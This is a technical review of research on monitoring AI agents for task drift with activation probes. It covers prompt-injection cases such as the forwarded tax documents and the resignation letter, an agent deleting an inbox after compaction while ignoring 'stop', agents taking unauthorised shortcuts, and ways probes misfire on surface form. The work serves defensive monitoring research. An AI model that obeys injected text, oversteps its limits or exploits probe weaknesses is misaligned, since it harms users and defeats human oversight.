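# Detecting when an AI agent abandons its assigned task from its activations

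## What it means for an agent to leave its task, and what a monitor reads

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a browser or a mail program and reading what they return. Task drift occurs when the task the agent is working on departs from the one its user assigned. A monitor can look for drift in what the agent writes and does, or in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Detecting drift from activations is a statistical problem in which readings arrive one after another, and an alarm should sound soon after a change but rarely when nothing has changed.

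Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread emails in an inbox. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent complies, it stops summarising and starts forwarding the documents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's post about its browser agent, gives this hypothetical example and also describes an attack that worked. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply.

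A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone hides in text the agent should treat only as data. Suppose the email run lasts 40 steps and the agent opens the malicious message at step 17. The agent works on the user's task for the first 16 steps and on something else from step 17 on, so step 17 is the change point. A monitor, which is software that watches the run, has no advance information about when the change point will come or whether there will be one.

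### Four departures that look alike

An agent may delete or send something nobody asked it to for at least four reasons: outside text redirected it, it lost part of its instructions over a long run, it tried to do the task and failed, or the user changed the request. These causes call for different responses.

Redirection by outside text, as in the email example, has the clearest definition. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) count any deviation from the task that external data causes, even when the injected instruction is harmless. Their definition depends on where an instruction came from, so monitoring doesn't require the difficult judgement of whether the instruction is malicious. They compare this to the rule that computer memory should hold either data or executable code, but never both at once.

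An agent can gradually lose its task without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting her inbox. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the large inbox triggered compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and the summary omitted her instruction. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

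Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions, compacted its history into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and then told it to continue without authorising deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction but made deletions in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the constraint (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Restating the constraint reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so forgetting explains much of the behaviour but not all.

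How often this happens in ordinary use is less clear. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, which mostly planted a constraint once in a very long history, compaction kept only 17% of constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept around 81% of the constraints users had set, though instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The effect can also occur without compaction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), three of the four models with detailed data followed prohibitions less as a conversation lengthened but continued to meet positive requirements.

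So an agent can keep its goal and lose the limits on how to pursue it, which is the central finding of *The Missing Boundary* (2026). In its experiments, agents never overstepped those limits when the compacted text preserved them, but the rate rose to 87% when the text left them out. A monitor that reads task identity, meaning which task or type of task the agent is working on, could miss this failure. Yue's agent was still cleaning an inbox when it deleted the emails, so the monitor's reading could have stayed the same throughout.

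Agents can also overstep their limits without forgetting anything. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 648 tasks, each with a sufficient permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable of the 13 models took such shortcuts in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks at least one run across eight models succeeded without overstepping. Because this stress test puts a temptation in every task, its rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in normal use. A monitor's definition of "the task" should still include the task's limits, which a reading of the goal alone will not cover.

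An agent that edits the wrong file because it misread an error message has failed, but it has not left its task. This kind of failure is hard to distinguish from abandonment from outside. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents broke a rule in their instructions. Two models broke it more often as the work went on, even with no pressure to do so. Pattern matching on the code counted these as violations, but another model that looked for explicitly planned violations did not flag them, and the researchers suspect that the agents were simply unable to comply.

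The remaining case is a legitimate change of task, in which the user withdraws or replaces a request. The agent should follow the change, but agents are bad at this. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks stated in one message with the same tasks given through a dialogue with many revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the single-message tasks and 18% of the dialogue versions in the hardest condition, while GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%. A monitor that still used the first request as its reference would flag an agent that followed the revision and miss one that ignored it.

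A drift monitor should therefore flag redirection and loss, including the loss of a limit. It should give a separate warning for failure, which calls for help or a retry rather than containment. When the user changes the task, the monitor should raise no alarm but should update the task it compares the agent against. That update must come only through the user's own channel, because a line such as "Send my resignation letter" is an instruction if the user types it but an attack if it arrives in an email.

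### How much agents drift

The behavioural studies measure drift by scoring trades, code and tool calls, not by reading activations. They show that drift occurs but not that a probe can detect it.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and each step was a trading quarter. No stock purchase could serve both the assigned goal and the competing one. The agent came under pressure from news articles and stakeholder emails, none of which directly ordered a change of goal. The drift score is the share of the budget invested in goal-aligned stocks in an unpressured baseline run, minus the share in the test run, with negative values set to zero. If the agent invests 80% in aligned stocks at baseline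 and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

After 30 steps with a plain statement of the goal, scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic prompt nearly eliminated the effect, but not in a harder version where the agent first pursued a temporary goal for up to 64 steps and then had to return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 such steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 simulations, but in the longest and most pressured variant it failed to sell the ones it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction. Drift through inaction was generally larger, and a monitor reading an action log can spot a missing sale less easily than a bad purchase.

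Context length alone caused little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, drift mostly fell well below its original level. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They interpret this as pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the behaviour in its history, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

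*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran the original test with a stronger prompt and models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. But when each model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered. In a second simulation, a hospital triage queue, most models recovered from the same kind of handover, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Inherited drift fits the pattern-matching account, and it matters in practice because agents increasingly continue work that other agents began.

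Menon and colleagues also saw models that identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the old holdings. They classify this as drift because the prompt explicitly required using the whole budget. For a monitor that tracks which task the agent is pursuing, this looks more like failing at the task than leaving it, so a probe that classified the models as on task throughout might be correct.

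Pressure can also act gradually. Saebo and colleagues had coding agents carry out 12 requests in a codebase whose comments argued against a rule in the system prompt. GPT-5 mini, which was told to favour speed over repeated security checks, broke the rule in every run by the ninth step. This is redirection because the comments are outside text, but it lacks the sharp break seen with the forwarded tax documents. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch in real time because it is gradual, and each action looks plausible in its place.

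### Activations, probes and error rates

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces 131,072 activations per token, so a monitor normally reads only a small part of them, often from one middle layer. Abdelnabi and colleagues use the last token before the model starts to answer because they expect its activations to represent the task at hand. They compare the activations from before and after the model reads outside text, and call the difference the activation delta.

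A linear probe turns such a list into one score by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, and a constant of −0.2, the sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7. The logistic function then converts this to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.67. If the alarm threshold is 0.6, this score sets off the alarm. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until drifted cases score high and normal ones low.

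Probes are attractive as monitors because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) matched the accuracy of a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has deployed probes informed by this work. The paper's probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not task drift. Those trained on short inputs also generalised poorly to long ones, which could be a problem when monitoring long runs.

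At a given threshold, a probe has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps come after a drift and 950 do not. If the alarm sounds on 40 of the 50, the detection rate is 80% of drifted steps. If it also sounds on 19 of the 950, the false-alarm rate is 2% of normal steps. The false-alarm rate can be much higher when counted by run instead of by step. If the 950 normal steps come from ten runs of 95 steps each, the 19 false alarms could all fall in one run, for a per-run rate of 10%, or be spread across all ten, for a rate of 100%.

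Researchers often report the AUROC, a single figure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random drifted case scores higher than a random normal one. If three drifted steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four normal steps score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the drifted step scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

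A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. If every drifted step scores higher than 99% of normal steps but lower than the remaining 1%, the AUROC is 0.99. An operator who can tolerate a false alarm on only one normal step in 1,000 must set the threshold above all the drifted scores, so the monitor will miss every drifted step.

### Why the problem is sequential

These measures score each reading once, as a separate case. But the email agent produces a reading at each of its 40 steps, and after each one the monitor must either let the agent continue or raise an alarm, without seeing what comes next. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the general form of this problem, before it was applied to language models. An alarm at step 12 of the email run would be false, because the change comes at step 17. An alarm at step 20 would be correct,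 with a detection delay of three steps, but if the agent forwarded the documents at step 19, it would come too late to prevent this.

Repeated readings help because a shift too small to notice in one step may be clear over ten, and rules such as CUSUM add up the evidence. More readings also mean more chances for a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates this trade-off with simulated random numbers, not activations. One rule raised an alarm 60 samples after the change. A lower threshold would have caught the change much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

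This picture fits some of the four kinds of departure better than others. An injection can take hold only when the agent reads outside text, and the software records when compaction happens, so a monitor can check those steps most closely. When the agent gradually loses the task as its history grows, there is no such step to check, and there may be no single change point.

A false alarm interrupts sound work and takes a reviewer's attention, and reviewers who see many of them stop looking. A late alarm gives the agent time to do damage, as in the screenshot that Yue posted. At 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and wrote in capitals at 6:03, while it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

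## Detecting a change of task when outside text comes in

A prompt injection can start to influence an agent only when the agent reads outside text, so a monitor can check the activations right after it reads. TaskTracker, a method Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how far the outside text has moved the model's activations from where they were after the user's request alone.

### How TaskTracker works

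TaskTracker reads the same model's activations twice, once for the user's request alone, such as "Summarise my unread emails", and once for the request together with the outside text. It wraps each input in an eliciting prompt, a fixed template that tells the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The template ends with the unfinished sentence "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". TaskTracker records the activations of the last token at every layer, just before the model would begin its list.

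The model never writes the list. When Abdelnabi and colleagues let models answer, the activations were a better guide than the replies, which were often generic promises to understand the context and sometimes named tasks that nobody had set.

The next step is to subtract the activations for the request alone from those for the request plus the outside text, which gives the activation delta. Suppose that at one layer the request alone produces activations of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 (a real layer has thousands). Adding a harmless email changes them to 1.1, 0.4 and −0.1, so the delta is 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. Adding a poisoned email changes them to 2.3, −0.6 and 0.9, so the delta is 1.3, −1.1 and 1.1. Because the user's own request is the reference, nobody has to list the allowed tasks in advance.

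A linear probe turns the delta into a score. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer on deltas from texts labelled clean or poisoned.

They also tried a method that learns a distance. A small neural network takes the activations from several layers and maps them to a point described by 1,024 numbers. It trains on triplets, each made of a request alone, a request with clean text and a request with poisoned text. If D is the squared distance between two points, the quantity to reduce is

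D(request, clean) − D(request, poisoned) + 0.3,

with anything below zero counting as zero. If the clean text lies at 0.2 and the poisoned text at 0.4, the result is 0.1, so training keeps pushing them apart. Once the poisoned text reaches 0.5, the triplet has nothing more to teach. Triplets taken straight from the dataset soon became too easy, and the network generalised badly. The researchers therefore searched each batch for poisoned examples that the network still placed too close to the request. In use, the distance between the two readings is the score. Several of the experiments below rely on this learned distance and not on the linear probe.

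### Results by layer, and on harder text

The training set held 418,110 clean texts and as many poisoned ones. Most paired a Wikipedia paragraph with a question about it, and the poisoned version added an instruction at the beginning, middle or end. These instructions were ordinary requests and trivia questions, not attacks. The test set held 31,134 texts of each kind and used programming tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Every poisoned training text was longer than its clean partner, so a probe could have learned to detect length. The clean test examples came from a dataset with several paragraphs per question to guard against this.

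The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe on the test set.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.616 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
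| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The signal is weak at layer 0 and strong by layer 7, but deeper layers are not always better. In Llama-3 70B, the AUROC declines to 0.933 by the last of its 80 layers. Training on 5% of the data Abdelnabi and colleagues collected, about 40,000 examples, still gave an AUROC of 0.9986.

A harder test used about 13,000 examples from a private dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat it. The examples included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, code, tool use and subtly phrased injections. The Phi-3 14B probe's score fell from 0.996 on the original test set to 0.934, which means it misordered about one in 15 pairs of clean and poisoned texts, up from about one in 250. Retraining on data of the same kind raised the score to 0.989, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier trained on similar data. A team that deploys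 such a probe will therefore probably need examples from its own application.

The eliciting prompt may be unnecessary. Without it, the linear probe on Mistral 7B still reached 0.995 or more from layer 7 onwards. Omitting the prompt also avoids an extra pass through the model. The learned distance was less reliable without the prompt, falling to 0.604 when it combined the later half of the layers, though it reached 0.990 on layer 15 alone.

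### What the controls rule out

An AUROC near 1 shows that a probe can separate the two sets of texts, but not which difference between them it detects. An order to forward tax documents in the middle of a newsletter changes the subject, and a probe might detect only that change. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues made 1,204 poisoned examples in which the user's question and the injected question concerned the same paragraph. The probe on Phi-3 3.8B still scored between 0.98 and 0.999, so it does not need a change of topic. The exact values are less certain, because the paper prints the same five figures for a separate translation test, which looks like a copying error.

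The researchers then added the same questions to the clean texts, but phrased them as part of the prose ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France? The answer is Paris"), while the poisoned texts asked the model directly to answer. The probes at layers 0 and 7 did little better than chance (0.618 and 0.577), but those at layers 15 and 23 reached 0.989 and 0.997. The deeper probes therefore do not depend only on the presence of a question. The main test had hidden the weakness of the layer 7 probe, which scored 0.997 there for the same model. Choosing a layer therefore requires clean examples that resemble the attacks.

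Chat logs are a more natural source of such examples, because they are full of instructions that are not meant for the model summarising them. Abdelnabi and colleagues used the learned distance on Mixtral to compare three versions of a request to summarise 1,000 ChatGPT conversations. Clean texts had an average distance of 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. With a plain request, the chat logs averaged 1.15. Marking where the log began and ended, and telling the model not to follow instructions inside it, lowered the average to 1.03. A longer and more emphatic version lowered it to 0.54, about the same as clean text.

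The logs were the same each time, so their wording cannot explain why the distance fell. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the distance reflects which instructions the model is likely to attend to. But the emphatic wording is part of the user's request, so it also changes the reference reading, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A warning in the request does not hide every injection, since the distance stayed high at 1.46 when an injected text falsely indicated that the marked section had ended.

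The last control matters most for a drift monitor. The researchers let the models answer the poisoned prompts and used GPT-4 to classify whether each answer carried out the injected task, refused it or showed no reaction to it. The average distances for the three groups were similar. TaskTracker therefore detects that the model has perceived an instruction in the outside text, whether or not it abandons the user's task. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this an advantage because noticing attacks is easier than stopping them from succeeding. But an agent that opened the malicious email, refused the injected instruction and kept summarising would trigger the same alarm as one that forwarded the tax documents.

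### Perceiving an instruction and obeying it

Probes that detect the presence of an injection can do worse on attacks that succeed than on attacks that fail. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless texts for each of two models, and scored successful and failed attacks separately. On Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield, a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, had an AUROC of 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. Both patterns also appeared on a Gemma model.

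Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise, and therefore refuse, a blatant injection, while a subtle one leaves a weaker trace and steers the answer more. But they did not match the successful and failed attacks for wording or length, so differences in either may account for part of the gap. TaskTracker was not among the five methods. It may not share PIShield's weakness, because its distances were similar for obeyed and refused injections.

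Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether an attack will succeed. *BASIS*, a 2026 study that Gupta and Tembey summarise, did this on six models. Its probe for the presence of an injection detected injections perfectly, but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack success scored 0.953. The attack templates in *BASIS* instruct the model to reply with one exact string, which makes success unusually clear-cut.

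Detection is harder when an agent takes several steps. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. Its main probes detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection. For Qwen3-8B, these probes scored 0.959 to 0.976, while probes trained on attack success scored 0.825 to 0.891, according to Gupta and Tembey.

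A model's activations hold some information about whether it will obey an injected instruction, but a probe trained to detect injections does not necessarily capture that information. Recognizing an attack also gives the model little protection against following it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models reading web pages and found that in 74% of the cases where models followed an attack, they had flagged it in a separate detection test. That figure comes from the models' written answers, not from their activations. In practice, a monitor can either warn early about every injection or warn later, with less certainty, about the injections the model follows.

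### Following the distance word by word

TaskTracker normally takes one measurement, after the model has processed the whole text. Abdelnabi and colleagues also gave Mixtral a document one word at a time and measured the learned distance after each word. In a clean document, the distance fluctuated within a low range. In a poisoned one, it began to rise when the injected instruction started and kept rising as more of the instruction came in. The average over 2,300 poisoned examples showed the same pattern, as did 2,000 examples on Mistral 7B.

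The readings thus form a time series with a change point, which is the kind of input that sequential detection rules need to raise an alarm. They could also show where in a document the injection begins, so that software could cut it out. But the evidence is a limited test of an alarm, because the researchers aligned the examples on the known start of the injection before averaging them, which smooths out the noise a monitor would face in a single document. The series also covers one document rather than the successive steps of an agent's run.

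Repeated readings might help most with long documents, where a single reading at the end can miss an injection. PIShield also reads only the last token, although it does not subtract a reference. In *LongPIBench* (2026), it raised no false alarms on clean documents but missed 13% of the injections in code reviews, 34% in papers under review and 85% in collections of emails.

Reading the activations after every word would take a lot of compute if the model had to process the document again each time. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest placing the whole eliciting prompt after the text, so that the software can reuse the computation already done on the text.

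### Do the probes read meaning or surface form?

A probe could detect a poisoned email because the activations represent a new task, such as forwarding documents, or because the email is worded like a command, with an imperative verb or a phrase such as "please answer the following". A probe that detects only the wording would raise false alarms on harmless instructions and could miss an unusually worded attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open which of the two a probe detects. They note that the signal appears in early layers, which suggests wording, but also that requests with one task and requests with two fall into separate clusters, which suggests the activations carry some information about tasks.

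The strongest evidence that probes can respond to surface form comes from probes built for a different purpose. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations themselves rather than deltas. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. It dropped by 56 to 99 percentage points on harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets, and by 4 to 21 points on an unfamiliar set of harmless requests. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

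To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of them as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. When asked directly, the same models classified both harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly, so the probes had failed to use information that was available in the models.

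The rewrites that kept their structure are strong evidence that the probes rely on a shortcut. The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because these probes tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless, as they did with the new harmful datasets. Paraphrasing may have helped partly by making the text unfamiliar.

TaskTracker's training data avoids one cause of this failure. Wang and colleagues drew harmful and harmless requests from separate datasets, so a detector could learn differences in style between the datasets instead of harmfulness. TaskTracker's clean and poisoned training texts share the same paragraphs and user requests, and the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. A detector could still rely on the form of the injected command or the length it adds.

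Later work on harmful-input probes partly supports the criticism. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on a collection of 18 datasets, holding out one at a time, and the AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower than in ordinary testing, according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026). In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUROC by only 0.7 points, which is evidence against a simple dependence on trigger words. But in one of that paper's tests on a Llama model, a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.995.

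David and Fomin also tested how much an eliciting prompt helps. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, and they read the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points when the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when they were "A" and "B". An off-topic sentence of similar length made no difference. The benefit came from asking for a classification, regardless of what the classes meant, and they do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness. TaskTracker's prompt asks for a list of tasks instead of a classification, but its wording may matter just as little.

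Studies of injections have reached conflicting conclusions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a probe trained to detect malicious banners in the screenshots that a web agent reads. The probe distinguished pages with these banners from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998, but it scored the same on otherwise identical banners filled with scrambled characters and could not tell those from the real attacks (AUC 0.489). It did better against banners with a harmless command, ranking the attack higher in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may have picked up some meaning. With only 20 test runs, the study is a reason for caution but doesn't show how common the problem is.

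Dong and colleagues address this by using more training data. Their probes on eight models scored 0.934 to 0.979 on AgentDojo cases where the application, the attack and the system prompt were all new. The gap between training and test scores shrank as the training set grew, which they take as a sign that the probes relied less on shortcuts. The Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks. A probe trained only on English scored 0.940 on Chinese, which is higher than it would have scored if it only detected English command phrases.

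But testing on new attacks and applications cannot expose a shortcut that is present throughout the benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated this kind of test on six models and added a classifier that does not use the model, only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text. This classifier scored 0.91 to 0.98. When they compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, the probes' median score fell to 0.87 in familiar applications. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

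Fitting the probe by a different method raised the median from 0.87 to 0.92, and adding matched examples of this kind to the training data raised it to 0.98. The new method alone still flagged 95% of the harmless notices, and the added examples cut this to 11%. They also reduced false alarms on harmless instructions meant for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, from 81% to 33%, although the training data contained none of those instructions. The probes can therefore learn more than position and formatting if their training data requires it. Kale and Vishwanath also found that a text classifier trained on the same examples separated attacks from matched clean moments at least as well, so success on that test does not prove that a probe detects meaning. They point out that TaskTracker's before-and-after comparison holds the conversation fixed, which should remove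 the position shortcut, but they did not test it on their harmless notices.

Besides task content and the form of a command, the activations may also represent who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained probes on identical web text placed inside the markers for different roles, such as user, system and tool, so that only the markers differed between examples. When applied to attacks, these probes showed that the model represented injected text as the role it imitated. Attacks worked better the more their text resembled the user's, and Gupta and Tembey report that success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest resemblance scores to 70% in the group with the highest. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that the role signal survives changes in both content and format, but that a readable signal does not necessarily drive the agent's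 next action.

This account fits the TaskTracker controls well. A question woven into the prose is addressed to a human reader, and a strong warning attributes the commands in a chat log to someone else. In both cases the topic and much of the wording can stay the same while the apparent speaker changes. The account also fits some of Dong and colleagues' results. They tested 128 possible descriptions of what their probes detect, measuring whether the model's endorsement of each description tracked the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the description that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. For the much larger Kimi-K3, the best match was the risk of following embedded instructions instead of the user's original task, which is closer to task drift. These are correlations, but they suggest that probes with similar scores may rely on different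 signals in different models.

The safest interpretation of this evidence is that a TaskTracker alarm means the model has read text it treats as a command. None of the experiments shows that the probe identifies which task the command sets or which task the agent works on afterwards. This kind of probe also has nothing to detect when an agent loses its instructions during compaction, because no new command arrives.

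## Reading the task and approaching failure during a multi-step run

TaskTracker can show that an agent has just read something it treats as a command. Monitoring a whole run requires a measurement at every step, even when the agent has read no new text. Researchers have trained some probes to identify which task an agent is working on and others to predict whether its run will fail. Some papers treat predicted failure as a sign of drift, although an agent can fail while still working on its assigned task.

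### From task vectors to tool choices

The idea that a model holds its current task in a readable form predates most work on agents. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models a few examples of a task, such as "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", and copied the activations of one middle layer at the last arrow. They inserted these activations, which they called a task vector, into a prompt with only a new country and an arrow. The model usually answered with the capital, so the task vector carried most of what the examples had conveyed. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd and colleagues traced similar vectors to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

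Those tasks took a word or so to complete, while an agent may need dozens of steps and usually gets its task as an instruction. Later work has studied the choices an agent makes as it works. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a probe identified the right tool among 14 in a simulated airline service with 61% to 89% accuracy across five models, compared with about 7% by chance. All 14 tools concern the same subject, so the probe could not have relied on topic alone. Pushing the activations along a single direction also changed which tool the model chose, so this signal, like a task vector, affects what the model does.

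A tool choice is still much narrower than a task. An agent summarising a user's emails and another searching them for tax documents both call the tool that opens a message.

### Goal-Drift Probes

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, is the most direct attempt to follow an agent's task from its activations. The agent was the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, playing ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a household. A typical task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. At each step the agent writes a short thought and an action, and the game describes what the agent can now see. Linear probes read activations from the middle of the network, some to identify the type of task and others to predict failure.

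The task probes reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, which is the average of the accuracies for each task type, so a probe cannot score well by favouring the most common type. The paper's abstract does not state the number of types. ALFWorld has six task families, according to *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), so chance would be 16.7% if the probes chose among all six.

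The result is well above chance, but it may not show that the probe detects which task the agent is pursuing, as a drift monitor must. The user's instruction normally stays in the agent's context for the whole run, and in ALFWorld it often names the task type with a word such as "clean" or "heat". A probe could pick up that word whatever the agent was doing. Researchers would have to rule this out by testing the probe on runs where the agent pursues a task other than the one it was given, and the abstract reports no such test.

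The failure probes predicted three steps in advance that a run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989. The table lists this result and the further tests.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original data, three steps ahead | 0.989 |
| After removing the step number | 0.939 or more at every layer |
| Task types left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| Two fresh collections with new random seeds | 0.88–0.91 |
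| A separate ALFWorld set, about 970 runs | 0.88–0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the agent | 0.97–0.98 |

The probe misordered about one in 90 pairs of failing and successful cases on the original data, but about one in ten on the fresh collections. Unfamiliar tasks probably didn't cause the drop, because the probe did no worse on task types it had not seen. It had probably learned a pattern specific to the original data. An operator running the same agent in the same game should therefore expect an AUC near 0.9 rather than 0.989.

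### Controls for step number, random weights and shuffled labels

A failure probe in ALFWorld could do well by recovering only the step number from the activations. Successful runs end as soon as the agent finishes, while failed ones often continue to the step limit. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) shows that a simple script finishes unseen games in 9.7 steps on average, under a limit of 50. A run still going at step 40 is probably failing, and the probe could predict this without any information about the task.

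*Goal-Drift Probes* controls for this by subtracting from each activation the value predicted by a linear fit to the step number. Suppose an activation averages 1.0 at the start of a run and rises by 0.05 per step. At step 40 the line predicts 3.0, so a reading of 3.4 leaves 0.4 for the probe to use. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above after this subtraction, so most of the signal does not depend on a steady trend over time. But the subtraction removes only linear trends, so an activation that stays flat for 30 steps and then jumps would still distinguish late steps from early ones. A stricter control would compare failed and successful runs at the same step number.

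The random-projection control replaces the probe's learned weights with random ones. With thousands of activations per layer, even an arbitrary weighted sum may differ somewhat between failed and successful runs, for example because activations grow larger as the context fills up, so the learned probe has to score higher than a random one. In the shuffled-label control, researchers assign the labels "failed" and "succeeded" at random and retrain the probe. The probe then has nothing to learn, so any score above 0.5 comes from luck or a fault in the testing procedure. The failure probes scored far above both controls and a predictor based on the agent's behaviour.

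These tests make it unlikely that the signal is noise, but they don't show whether it comes from the run in progress or from the difficulty of the task.

### Predicting failure from the first round

Ruan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the first six rounds of a run, using activations from one layer at the last token of the agent's action. Their main tests used three small models in TextCraft, where an agent crafts an item from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. They wanted to save computing time by stopping runs early if they were going to fail, and did not present the probes as drift detectors.

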